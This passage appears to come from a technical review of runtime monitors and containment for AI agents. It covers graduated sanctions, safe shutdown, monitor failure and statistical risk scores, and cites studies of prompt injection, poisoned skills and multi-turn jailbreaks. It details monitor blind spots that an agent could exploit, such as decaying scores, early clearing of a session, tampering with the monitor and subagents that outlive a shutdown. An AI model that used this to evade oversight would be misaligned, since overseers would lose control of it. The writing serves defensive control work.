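- **State-preserving monitoring:** the agent keeps working while the framework collects more data and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions.
- **Planning intervention:** the agent may finish its current task but may not make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
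- **Tool restriction:** the agent loses certain kinds of tools or receives safer versions, such as read-only ones.
- **Execution isolation:** the agent continues in a controlled environment with simulated tool results.

The framework reserves emergency termination, which lies outside its four levels, for critical violations that those levels have failed to contain. Planning intervention suits a trading agent that must complete the second half of a hedge, but the monitor has to recognise where one task ends and the next begins. This is easier in a bank's fixed workflows than in an open-ended coding session.

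The response depends on the agent as well as on the violation. MI9 scores each agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, four each under autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent retains over time). The Agency-Risk Index is

ARI = (sum of the twelve scores) / 36

An agent belongs to the lowest tier if its index is at most 0.25. The second tier goes up to 0.50, the third up to 0.75, and the fourth covers anything higher. The coding agent might score 8 for autonomy, 7 for adaptability and 2 for continuity, since it remembers nothing between sessions. Its index would be 17/36, or 0.47, which puts it in the second tier. Permanent memory might raise its continuity score to 7 and its index to 0.61. This would move it to the third tier, where the same violation brings stronger containment.

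This weighting is reasonable if more independent agents do more harm before anyone notices. But stopping them can also do more harm, as with the trading agent. The index also measures how independently an agent operates but not what it can reach, so a coding agent with access to a production database scores the same as one confined to a test copy. Wang and colleagues cover this with separate scores for context, such as whether the potential loss is below $10,000 or above $100,000 and how hard it would be to recover.

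They leave each organisation to work out how to combine the tier with the context. Their formula picks the most probable containment level given the tier, the context and the organisation's policy, but they do not supply the probabilities. The most probable level also may not be the one with the lowest expected loss. Their example for an investment bank is more useful because it names concrete triggers. A trading agent is monitored more closely when it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy. It loses access to tools if it touches an unauthorised financial instrument, and is isolated if its position exceeds 150% of the limit.

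Wang and colleagues tested MI9 and two other set-ups, each of which paired tracing software with a rule engine, on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them harmless. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations. The other two detected 93.98% and 68.52%, and blocked 11.6% and 2.0%.

The test provides little evidence about real agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, the agents' actions and the governance logs, and a Gemini model then judged the results. The high detection rate may therefore show mainly that a language model can describe MI9 working as designed. No real agent lost its tools or entered isolation, and the test compared only whole systems, so the results cannot show whether four levels work better than one.

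The reported false-positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of detections that were false, not the share of harmless cases that were flagged, so it depends on how common violations are. About 65% of the test scenarios contained an attack. If a monitor caught every harmful session and raised an alarm in 1% of harmless ones, about 0.5% of its alarms would be false in that mixture, but 91% would be false if only one session in 1,000 were harmful. The test also had only 362 harmless scenarios, too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate per session. Even if none of them had raised an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8%.

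### DreamGuard's three-way decision

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler scheme, in which the monitor can only pass, hold or block each action. A small neural network scores each action twice before it runs. One score estimates the action's immediate danger, and the other also includes risk that has built up over the session. The monitor blocks the action if the immediate score reaches its threshold. If only the combined score reaches its own threshold, the monitor holds the action, so weaker evidence from many actions leads to a hold rather than a block.

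Lin and colleagues tried this on an agent running GPT-5.1 with simulated tools, in 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones.

| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| TS-Guard, the safest rival | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

DreamGuard made 26 more cases safe and lost two harmless tasks, which is a good trade for most deployments. It beat TS-Guard by only three cases, which is weak evidence that it is better.

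It did less well on harmless sessions in some of the recorded benchmarks. It interrupted 3.7% of harmless held-out sessions from SafetyDrift, the dataset used to train it and set its thresholds. With the same thresholds, it interrupted 29.4% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use under prompt injection. At the prices in the coding example, the AgentDojo rate would cost an average of $0.59 per harmless session if every interruption were a $2 hold, and $118 if every one were a $400 termination. The published rates count holds and blocks together, so they do not show how many harmless sessions were held rather than blocked, or whether having a hold improved the results. Lin and colleagues say only that a hold triggers a "conservative intervention" and leave the details to whoever deploys the system.

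The timing results give a reason to want a hold. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of harmful sessions, on average 3.6 actions ahead. Because the agent has done nothing hazardous at that point, a request for review is easier to justify than a refusal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that DreamGuard cannot suggest a safe replacement for the action it stops, though doing so would reduce the disruption.

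Checking every action also takes time. DreamGuard needs about 25 milliseconds per check, or 5 seconds over a session of 200 actions. GuardAgent, which relies on a language model's reasoning, averaged about 6.3 seconds per check in the same tests, which would add 21 minutes over the same session.

### Microsoft's restrictions on risky agents

Microsoft announced a commercial version of graduated sanctions on 19 October 2026. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that the system gives each agent a risk score and updates it continuously from identity, device, cloud and network signals. As the score rises, the system might first limit the agent to read-only access. It can then hold higher-impact actions for human approval, and at the top of the scale it isolates or stops the agent's runtime, the environment in which the agent operates.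 *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) lists the same main powers.

*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of its October features, presents them as a way to contain agent risk and adapt protection continuously. Microsoft's technical documentation describes a blunter control, a policy template that blocks any agent identity its software rates as high risk. The October features add less severe responses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains that security teams can use them to tighten access during a task without necessarily ending the work.

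Microsoft puts read-only access before human approval, while MI9 introduces human checkpoints at its mildest level. Neither order suits every task. Read-only access barely affects an agent that summarises sales figures, but it stops an agent that has to edit a script from doing its job. For the second agent, pausing for human approval is much milder.

Microsoft attaches the score to the agent's identity, whereas the coding example scored a single session. A restriction can therefore stay in place when a compromised agent moves to another task, but a false alarm can also disrupt all of the agent's tasks. Separate AI agents investigate when a score changes, and Riley reports that they can recommend containment or apply it themselves, under policies and approval rules that people control.

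Access limits also reduce the harm an agent can do before any suspicion arises. An agent receives only the access its task requires, only for as long as the task lasts, and never more than the employee it works for has. This lowers H in the expected-loss formula for every session, so the monitor can wait for more evidence before responding to ambiguous actions.

A risk score restricts an agent only if a policy acts on it. Microsoft warns in its security guidance that, without a policy to block high-risk agents, its system can record an agent as high risk and still issue the tokens an attacker needs. An auditor should trigger each response level and check that the agent loses the access that level is meant to remove.

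### Violations that need an immediate response

Gradual escalation works only if the monitor can safely wait for more evidence. Waiting is usually unsafe when an action is irreversible, when data is about to leave the organisation, or when the agent interferes with the monitor.

The monitor has to act before the first irreversible action or outgoing transfer runs, but its response can still be mild. If an agent tries to delete something and the user may have wanted that, a hold is enough, because a person can confirm the deletion in a minute. If the agent tries to send data to an unapproved destination, the monitor can deny the transfer and let the session continue under closer watch. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its Defender software would block coding agents at runtime when they showed malicious behaviour, such as trying to exfiltrate sensitive data. In the bank example from Wang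 and colleagues, a research agent is isolated as soon as it attempts external communication while preparing a client report.

Once an agent has tampered with the monitor by stopping it, editing its log or rewriting the approval rules, no score the monitor calculates for that session is reliable. Very few harmless tasks require such access, and an agent whose job is to maintain the monitor can work on a copy. Any attempt at tampering should therefore lead to an immediate pause and a call to a person. Making tampering impossible is better still. Riley reports that Microsoft places the monitoring outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent cannot switch it off.

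Fixed rules have several advantages over scores. They need no estimate of the probability that a session is harmful, an agent cannot get around them by persuasion, and an auditor can test them one by one. They can also cover sequences of actions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a bank transfer starts a 60-second timer, and MI9 may report a violation if a manager has not approved the transfer in time.

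The case against having many rules is that their errors add up. If each of 100 rules wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless sessions, and the errors were independent, the rules together would stop 9.5%. Rules also overlap, so MI9 needs priorities to settle conflicts. It typically limits a sequence to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit it. Even a simple rule like the 60-second one seems able to raise a false alarm when a log message arrives late, although Wang and colleagues say that late messages can only make their rules miss violations. If a manager approves the transfer after 40 seconds but the message recording the approval is badly delayed, MI9 will report a violation that never happened.

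A fixed response is also only as reliable as the detection that triggers it. A network control can identify an unapproved destination exactly, but deciding whether a client report contains proprietary information takes judgement, and an automatic penalty will be wrong whenever that judgement is wrong. The list of prohibitions should therefore be short and cover only actions that could cause serious, lasting harm, that a control can recognise exactly, and that few harmless sessions would need to take. The monitor can score all other actions.

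### How to stop an agent safely

When shutting down an agent, the control software should first block new actions and new subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of its work. Otherwise, the agent may create work faster than the software can stop it.

Stopping an agent can leave operations half finished. Databases can group changes into transactions that either complete in full or have no effect, so the software can cancel an incomplete one. Payments and trades with outside parties rarely work like this, so if the agent is stopped between two steps, somebody has to complete the second or reverse the first. The designer should write down in advance where each multi-step operation can safely stop and what would complete or reverse it. Trusted software should carry out those steps, because telling the agent to finish its current task is dangerous if that task is an attack.

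Wang and colleagues warn that an abrupt shutdown can corrupt an agent's state or trigger unexpected recovery behaviour. For example, many systems automatically restart a crashed program, which would put the agent back to work. Some agents do safety work, so the organisation needs a replacement ready in case a monitor blocks one. Blocking an agent that oversees risk for a trading desk, for instance, may leave the desk unsupervised.

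Subagents can keep running after the main agent stops. MI9 tracks which agent delegated work to which, so that when the main agent loses a permission, its subagents can lose it too. Otherwise, an agent that could no longer write to a database could ask a subagent to do it. A violation by a subagent can also lead to closer monitoring of the agent that created it. Monitors also need to account for background processes and scheduled jobs, which a record of delegation between agents may not include.

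The software should withdraw the agent's credentials as early as possible, but a rollback may need access to the same systems. The clean-up software should therefore have its own credentials, so that it can still repair a database after an agent suspected of theft has lost access.

Before anyone deletes the agent's temporary environment, the software should save the agent's working text, its actions and their results, the changed files and the monitor's scores. Investigators will need these to decide whether the stop was a false kill. The record should be stored where the agent cannot write to it, and few people should be able to read it, since it may contain the token that caused the alarm.

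### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. The designer has to decide beforehand whether agents then continue without it (failing open) or wait until it is working again (failing closed).

The same cost comparison applies when the monitor goes down. Suppose 100 sessions are running, one session in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful session does $50,000 of damage. Letting them all continue has an expected cost of $5,000. If a delay costs $10 per session, pausing them all costs $1,000, so the system should fail closed. If a harmful session could do only $1,000 of damage, the expected harm would be $100, and the system should let the sessions continue.

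Most organisations can do better than applying one rule to every action when the monitor is down. Agents could keep reading approved files and editing their own project folders, while uploads, payments and permanent deletions wait. The layer that enforces this must work without the monitor and detect when the monitor has stopped. A regular signal from the monitor is enough to detect a crash, provided the layer treats a missing signal as a failure.

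An attacker may crash the monitor deliberately, which removes the protection if the system fails open and stops everybody's work if it fails closed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9's own mechanisms could be attacked and leave adversarial tests of them to future work.

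## Turning a stream of actions into a running score

A monitor that judges each action alone treats the fifth suspicious action in a session exactly as it treated the first. Suppose, using invented numbers for the coding agent, that one session in 100,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 20% of the actions in a harmful session and 2% of those in a harmless one. A flag is then ten times as likely in a harmful session, so a single flag raises the probability of harm from 0.001% to about 0.01%. With $50,000 at stake, that is just enough to justify holding the action for a person to review. A monitor that ignores earlier flags will hold each later flagged action too, but will never restrict the agent. Ending the session at the first flag would be worse, because a third of harmless sessions with 20 actions contain at least one flag.

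*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker pressed an agent to approve a 20-million-yuan invoice for a fake trade. Each of the agent's five steps had a risk score of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A monitor that checked the steps one at a time let the approval through, although the total score was high enough to cause concern.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating a deployed model's work as a chain of dependent events instead of a set of isolated answers. Xie's general rule raises an alarm as soon as some function of all the scores so far exceeds a threshold. The methods below use different functions, which differ mainly in how long an old flag continues to count.

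### Six running scores

In the formulas, x_t is 1 if the monitor flags action t and 0 if it does not. R_t is the likelihood ratio, the probability of that result in a harmful session divided by its probability in a harmless one. In the example, R_t is 0.2/0.02, or 10, for a flagged action and 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, for an unflagged one.

| Score | Value after action t | What it keeps | What it drops |
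|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | C_t = x_{t−w+1} + … + x_t | The last w actions, at equal weight | Everything older, all at once |
| Leaky bucket | B_t = max(0, B_{t−1} − r × d_t) + x_t, where d_t is the time since the last action | Recent flags | r units a second, even while the agent is idle |
| Exponentially weighted average | E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1} | Every action, at a shrinking weight | Nothing completely |
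| CUSUM | S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k) | Flags above an allowance of k per action | Everything before the total last reached zero |
| Sequential probability ratio test | L_t = L_{t−1} + ln R_t | All the evidence until it reaches a verdict | Everything after the verdict |
| Bayesian updating | odds_t = odds_{t−1} × R_t | The base rate and all the evidence | The order and spacing of the flags |

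A sliding window is the easiest method to explain to a user or an auditor, because the rule is something like "four flags in ten actions". But a flag counts in full until it is ten actions old and then stops counting, so a session can drop below the threshold in one step.

A monitor can keep score with a leaky bucket, a method network engineers use to limit traffic. Each flag adds one unit to the bucket, which drains at a steady rate, and the monitor raises an alarm if the bucket overflows. Because the bucket drains over time, it may empty while an agent waits ten minutes for a build to finish, even though the agent has done nothing to justify a lower score. If the bucket instead drains by a fixed amount per action, it behaves almost exactly like a CUSUM.

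An exponentially weighted average gives the latest action a weight of λ and shrinks all earlier weights at each step. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual for quality-control software, it behaves similarly to a plain average over w observations when λ = 2/(w + 1). For a window of ten actions, λ would be about 0.18, and an action's weight would halve about every three and a half actions. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains that such an average responds to a shift sooner than a chart of single measurements because it uses all the past data. This advantage is limited to small shifts, and Rogue Wave's *EWMA* notes that the average is slower than such a chart when the shift is large, which is a drawback if one action can do grave harm.

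The CUSUM also comes from quality control, where it detects small, lasting changes in a production process. It adds up the flags, subtracts an allowance k at every step to offset the occasional flags in a harmless session, and raises an alarm when the total reaches h. The allowance has to lie between the two flag rates. The statistics package JMP sets k by default to half the shift the user wants to detect, which here would be the midpoint, 0.11.

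For flags that are simply present or absent, the likelihood ratios give a better value of k. A flagged action adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the logarithm of the odds, and an unflagged one subtracts 0.20. Dividing both by their difference of 2.51 gives x_t − 0.081, so k should be about 0.08. The total then rises by an average of 0.12 per action in a harmful session and drifts back towards zero in a harmless one. Because the total cannot fall below zero, an agent cannot use a long spell of ordinary work to offset later flags. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* describes the international standard for CUSUM charts, which covers both measurements and yes-or-no data. The standard includes a version called fast initial response, which starts the total above zero so that it reacts sooner if something is wrong from the start.

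Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios. The designer chooses α, the chance of an alarm in a harmless session, and β, the chance of clearing a harmful one. The test stops and raises an alarm when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), or stops and clears the session when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to check whether an agent's pass rate has dropped, because each trial costs money and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average.

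The lower boundary is a problem in a live session. With α at 0.1% and β at 10%, twelve unflagged actions in a row clear the session, but the agent may read a planted instruction at the thirteenth. A CUSUM with k at 0.08 is in effect the same test, restarted whenever the total falls to zero.

Bayesian updating starts from the base rate and multiplies the odds of harm by R_t after every action. The result is a probability, so the monitor can use it directly in the expected-loss rule. In this simple form, however, unflagged actions lower the odds without limit. After 100 of them, it would take nine flags in a row to bring the probability back to the base rate. The cause is the assumption that a session is either harmful from the start or harmless to the end, which is wrong for an agent that someone hijacks halfway through.

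The designer can correct this by allowing for a small chance, ρ, at each step that the session turns harmful. Before each update, the monitor replaces p with p + (1 − p)ρ. If ρ is 1 in 20 million, which spreads the base rate over 200 actions, two flags are enough after the same 100 unflagged actions.

### One sequence of flags through three scores

Suppose the monitor flags only actions 3, 8, 14, 17 and 20 of a session. The table tracks a ten-action window, a CUSUM with k = 0.08 and the simple Bayesian score. The last column gives the response with the lowest expected loss when $50,000 is at stake.

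| After action | Flags in the last 10 actions | CUSUM | Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.007% | Log |
| 8 | 2 | 1.52 | 0.03% | Hold |
| 14 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.11% | Hold |
| 17 | 3 | 2.80 | 0.71% | Restrict |
| 20 | 3 | 3.56 | 4.5% | Terminate |
| 30, with no more flags | 0 | 2.76 | 0.62% | Restrict |

A window that needs four flags never raises an alarm here. One that needs three raises an alarm at action 17, while a CUSUM with h = 3 raises one at action 20. A window can therefore raise an alarm sooner than a CUSUM, but it loses evidence much faster. In the last row, where the monitor has let the session continue, no flags remain in the window after ten quiet actions. The other two scores have fallen but still retain most of the evidence.

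The Bayesian calculation is short enough to do by hand. With five flags in 20 actions, the combined likelihood ratio is 10⁵ × 0.816¹⁵, or about 4,760. Multiplying by odds of 1 to 100,000 gives 0.048, which is a probability of 4.5%. Other counts work the same way:

| Flags in 20 actions | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of harm | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.003% | Log and allow |
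| 3 | 32 | 0.03% | Hold |
| 4 | 389 | 0.4% | Restrict |
| 5 | 4,760 | 4.5% | Terminate |

Each extra flag also replaces an unflagged action, so it multiplies the odds by about 12. The best response therefore goes from doing nothing to termination within three flags. This result depends heavily on the assumed flag rates. If the monitor flagged 4% of harmless actions instead of 2%, five flags would give a probability of 0.2%, and the best response would be a hold.

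### Flags that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the flags are independent once we know whether the session is harmful, so that one flag doesn't change the probability of another. Real sessions often break this assumption. Suppose a developer's agent wrongly assumes that a shared test server belongs to its own project. It lists the server's files, changes a setting, restarts a service, clears a cache and opens a port, and the monitor flags all five actions. The score counts the flags as five separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from one misunderstanding.

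Suppose that, after the first of these flags, the other four were equally likely in a harmful and a harmless session. Each of the four would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 10. The probability of harm after 20 actions would be 0.0005%, so the monitor should do nothing, but the simple formula gives 4.5%, which is high enough to kill the session. Even if each repeated flag doubled the odds of harm, the probability would be just under 0.008%, slightly too low for a hold.

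The same mistake can make a session look too safe. Fifteen unflagged actions divide the odds by 21 in the example, but if all 15 are routine reads of the same folder, they are weak evidence of what the agent will do with a password. The monitor can also be the common cause, since a monitor that has misread the user's request will probably misjudge every action the agent takes to carry it out.

The simplest remedy is to group flags by cause. The monitor can group flags that involve the same rule and target, count the first at full weight and the next few at a fraction of it, and cap the group's total. In the server example, a cap equal to two ordinary flags would keep the session well below the termination threshold. The cap should apply only to suspicion, not to damage, because five changes to somebody else's server can do five times the damage of one. It should also exclude attempts made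 after a denial, because they are new evidence.

With enough recorded sessions, a designer can do better by estimating each ratio given what has already happened in the session. If a second flag on the same server follows the first in 80% of harmless sessions and 90% of harmful ones, its ratio is about 1.1. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) builds a monitor for control systems on this principle. The monitor multiplies factors that must each have an expected value of at most 1, given the past, if nothing is wrong. This requirement ensures that the chance of the product ever reaching 1/α in a harmless session is at most α, however long the session runs and however often the monitor checks. With a threshold of 1,000, the monitor would therefore stop at most one harmless session in 1,000.

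*E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of test to the scores that a verifier, a model that checks an agent's work, assigns after each step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that its statistic divides the probability of the whole sequence of scores in a failed run by the probability of the same sequence in a successful one, so it doesn't need to assume that the steps are independent. In practice, a team has to estimate these probabilities or the threshold from recorded runs, which weakens the guarantee, and the estimates don't cover kinds of work missing from those runs. Still, for a team with a few thousand labelled sessions, this seems a better basis for a score than hand-picked weights. Teams with only a few dozen should group and cap their flags.

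### Scores that fade or expire

FinHarness, the system that Jia and colleagues built for finance agents, has two scores with different memories. One follows the user's messages. Hand-written rules rate each message, for instance at 0.85 for coercion or urgency, and the session risk after message k is

C_k = max(σ_k, γC_{k−1})

where σ_k is the rating of the latest message. Normally γ is 0.7, so a weak signal of 0.30 falls to 0.21 after one quiet message and below 0.1 after four. If the user has cited a non-existent approval code, pretended that the system is in test mode or referred to something that the record does not support, γ becomes 1 and the risk never fades. This is a sensible distinction. An urgent tone may mean nothing, but a made-up approval code is just as incriminating ten messages later.

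The other score covers tool calls. Each call's score is the higher of the session risk and a risk based on the tool, its parameters and the order of the calls. If the last five scores add up to more than 1.0, FinHarness sends the latest call to a stronger judge, GPT-4o, instead of GPT-4o-mini. In the invoice example, the total reached 1.10 at the fifth step. FinHarness then gave the agent the evidence, and the agent passed the case to a person. Exceeding the threshold triggers a more careful check but does not itself restrict the agent, so a false alarm does little harm.

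Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on FinVault, a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Weaker judge at every step | 26.2% | 35.5% |
| Stronger judge at every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness with the stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |

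The window mainly saved money by reducing calls to the stronger judge from 646 to 138, but seven more attacks succeeded. It sent 19.8% of the calls in attacks and 20.3% of those in legitimate requests to the stronger judge, so it did not separate attacks from ordinary work. Jia and colleagues explain that escalation depends on how risky the tools are. That may be a reasonable way to allocate a costly check, but a score like this would be a poor basis for punishing an agent.

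On a second set of 856 attacks, 20.1% succeeded against FinHarness and 24.1% against the weaker judge alone. With FinHarness, the success rate of attacks with fabricated documents fell from 32.1% to 7.1%, but the rate for direct injections, which state the hostile instruction openly, rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. That increase is only four cases, because the set had just 24 direct injections.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, describe a monitor for coding agents whose score has six parts. D₁, D₂ and D₃ measure the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command. D₄ is the risk accumulated in the session, D₅ reflects how little the operator trusts the agent, and D₆ is evidence of planted instructions. In the high-security setting, the formula is

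score = (0.40 × max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + 0.25 × D₄ + 0.15 × D₅) × (1 + 0.70 × D₆/3)

The thresholds are 0.50 for medium risk, 1.20 for high and 1.80 for critical. Taking the maximum of the first three parts groups flags by cause within a single action, so one deletion isn't counted three times when its tool, target and command all look dangerous.

An action that scores 1 on the most dangerous of these three parts has a total of 0.40 if there is no other evidence, which is below medium. If recent events have raised D₄ to 2, the same action's total is 0.90. Strong evidence of planted instructions, with D₆ at 3, would multiply that total by 1.7 to give 1.53, which is high.

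D₄ depends on the clock. In the benchmark setting, a risky event stops counting after 300 seconds, so a long compile can erase a session's record. Speed also raises D₄. Ten calls to one tool within five seconds set it to 2, which adds 0.50 and is enough for a medium rating without any other evidence. A harmless agent that renames a function across a large project could easily work that fast. (ClawSentry clears simple reads of ordinary project files before it calculates the score, which removes one common source of such errors.)

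The tests used poisoned skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and scripts that hide an attack. Across five agents, 33.5% to 49.7% of attacks succeeded without ClawSentry, and 9.1% to 15.0% succeeded with it. Agents running with the monitor completed 98.7% of clean tasks, but when the package was poisoned, their completion rate was 5 to 15 percentage points lower than without the monitor.

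These results are only weak evidence for the score itself, partly because ClawSentry also inspects each package before the agent first uses it. Without this inspection, attack success in a sample of 60 cases rose from 12.7% to 23.7%. No published test removes D₄ or changes the weights. The score mainly helps decide which actions need a closer look. In one set of runs, ClawSentry sent 1,036 of 8,310 events to a language model and 114 to a slower investigation.

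### Scores that look ahead

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into producing harmful content. It monitors conversations rather than tool calls, looking for attacks spread over several turns. A small network uses the model's internal activity to give each turn a risk r between 0 and 1. SafeDream converts this risk to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), subtracts an allowance κ and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

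When a conversation's total enters a grey zone just below the alarm threshold, SafeDream simulates eight continuations with an attacker and eight with an ordinary user, each three turns long. If the simulated attacks raise the total far more than the harmless continuations do, SafeDream raises the alarm early. An agent monitor could use a similar zone to decide when to call a slower model or a person, so that only ambiguous sessions get those checks.

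On three benchmarks, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave in, and it wrongly stopped 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Yan and colleagues also removed one component at a time on the largest benchmark:

| Version | Attacks detected | False alarms per harmless conversation | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
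| Without the CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without the simulations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

The CUSUM reduced false alarms but also detected fewer attacks and detected them later. Raising the threshold without a CUSUM would involve the same kind of tradeoff, and the comparison does not show which approach is better.

Another test gives stronger support for using the whole conversation. Yan and colleagues measured how often a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless conversation, where 50% is chance. A network that processed each turn separately scored 52%, and one that used the sequence scored 91%. The second network dropped to 63% when the researchers shuffled the turns, so it relied heavily on their order, which plain counts and the simple Bayesian score ignore. The comparison between the two networks overstates the weakness of judging turns separately, though, because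 existing filters that do so scored 65% to 82% on the same benchmark.

SafeDream's allowance would need to change for long agent sessions. Yan and colleagues set this allowance, κ, to the average log-odds of harmless conversations, so the total has no tendency to fall when nothing is wrong, and random ups and downs will carry it away from zero. This hardly matters over five turns, the typical conversation length in the largest benchmark, but it could cause many false alarms over 200 actions. SafeDream also needs access to the model's internal activity, and all the experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

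*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that calculates the probability that an agent will stay safe from now on, instead of keeping a running total. The monitor, ProbGuard, describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts and learns from recorded runs how often one situation leads to another. It intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot plans to leave, its estimated probability of staying safe is 86%. This is below the 90% threshold, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt.

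In simulated household tasks, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared stopping the agent with warning it.

| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at 0.9 was safer and less disruptive than stopping it at 0.5, which supports trying a mild response early. Only the strictest stopping thresholds prevented more harm than the warning, and they also prevented most of the agent's work.

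ProbGuard did less well on a driving simulator. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. At 0.5 it raised false alarms on 75% of the safe drives. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that their statistical guarantee requires.

The method also assumes that the future depends only on the present situation. In the coding example, it would treat an upload by an agent that has just searched for other people's credentials like any other upload, unless the designer includes the search among the facts that describe the situation. A designer could combine the two approaches by including the level of a CUSUM among those facts.

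### One grave action or many small ones

A plain sum can hide the action that matters most. Suppose a monitor rates each action's severity from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm when the total reaches 3. An agent that makes 30 unnecessary edits, each rated 0.1, sets off the alarm, but one that deletes the production database doesn't, because it scores only 1. An average is even worse, because one action rated 1 among 19 harmless ones rated 0 averages 0.05, half the average for the unnecessary edits.

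FinHarness has this weakness in its five-call window. A dangerous parameter in the agent's first tool call scores 0.85, which is below 1.0, so the call goes to the weaker judge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that several single-step attacks were more successful against FinHarness than against the weaker judge alone, and recommend a fast rejection path for them. ClawSentry already has such a path. It rates a call that uses a high-danger tool on a credential or system file as critical before calculating a score, so a clean session history cannot lower the rating.

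SafeDream offers a subtler remedy by converting each turn's risk to log-odds. Before the allowance is applied, a risk of 0.5 adds 0 to the score, a risk of 0.9 adds 2.2, and a risk of 0.999 adds 6.9. One turn at 0.999 therefore counts about as much as three at 0.9, whereas on the original scale it would count for little more than one.

A severity rating combines how strongly an action suggests that the session is harmful with how much damage the action would do. A monitor should keep these two quantities separate. It should add the evidence to the running score, weighted by its likelihood ratio. If publishing an access token is 1,000 times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, one attempt should count as much as three ordinary flags. The potential damage belongs in H, the harm at stake in the expected-loss rule. If the next command could destroy a database worth $5 million, the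 switching point for a hold falls to 0.00008%. That is below the base rate of 0.001%, so the monitor should hold the command even at the start of a session, before any flags.

Many small actions should count for more than one grave action when their combined damage is greater. Deleting one file from a shared folder may cost $5 to fix, and at that rate an agent that deletes 48,000 files does $240,000 of damage. If each deletion looks innocent, a suspicion score may never rise, but a separate running total of files deleted, money spent or records read will detect the problem. That total should not fade with time, because the damage remains.

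## Setting the thresholds from base rates and harmless traffic

A designer turns a running score into a policy by choosing the score at which each response begins. Harmful sessions are so rare that even an accurate monitor will stop mostly harmless ones, and the right threshold depends heavily on how often harmless sessions reach it. A team can measure that rate from its own traffic, but it needs tens of thousands of sessions to check a threshold strict enough for termination.

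### Why most alarms are false

The best-known account of this problem dates from 2000, when Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what a detector would have to achieve on a small network. The invented network has a few dozen users and writes a million audit records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which affects about ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive. Suppose a detector recognises 70% of intrusive records and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000. Bayes' theorem gives the precision:

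(0.00002 × 0.7) / (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) = 58%

Counting alarms gives the same answer. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so a day has 100,000 events, two of which are intrusive. On average, the detector raises 1.4 true alarms and 1 false alarm a day.

Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of only 67%. If the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and precision would fall to about 2%. Axelsson doubted that even 58% was good enough. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false, though nobody had tested this on security staff.

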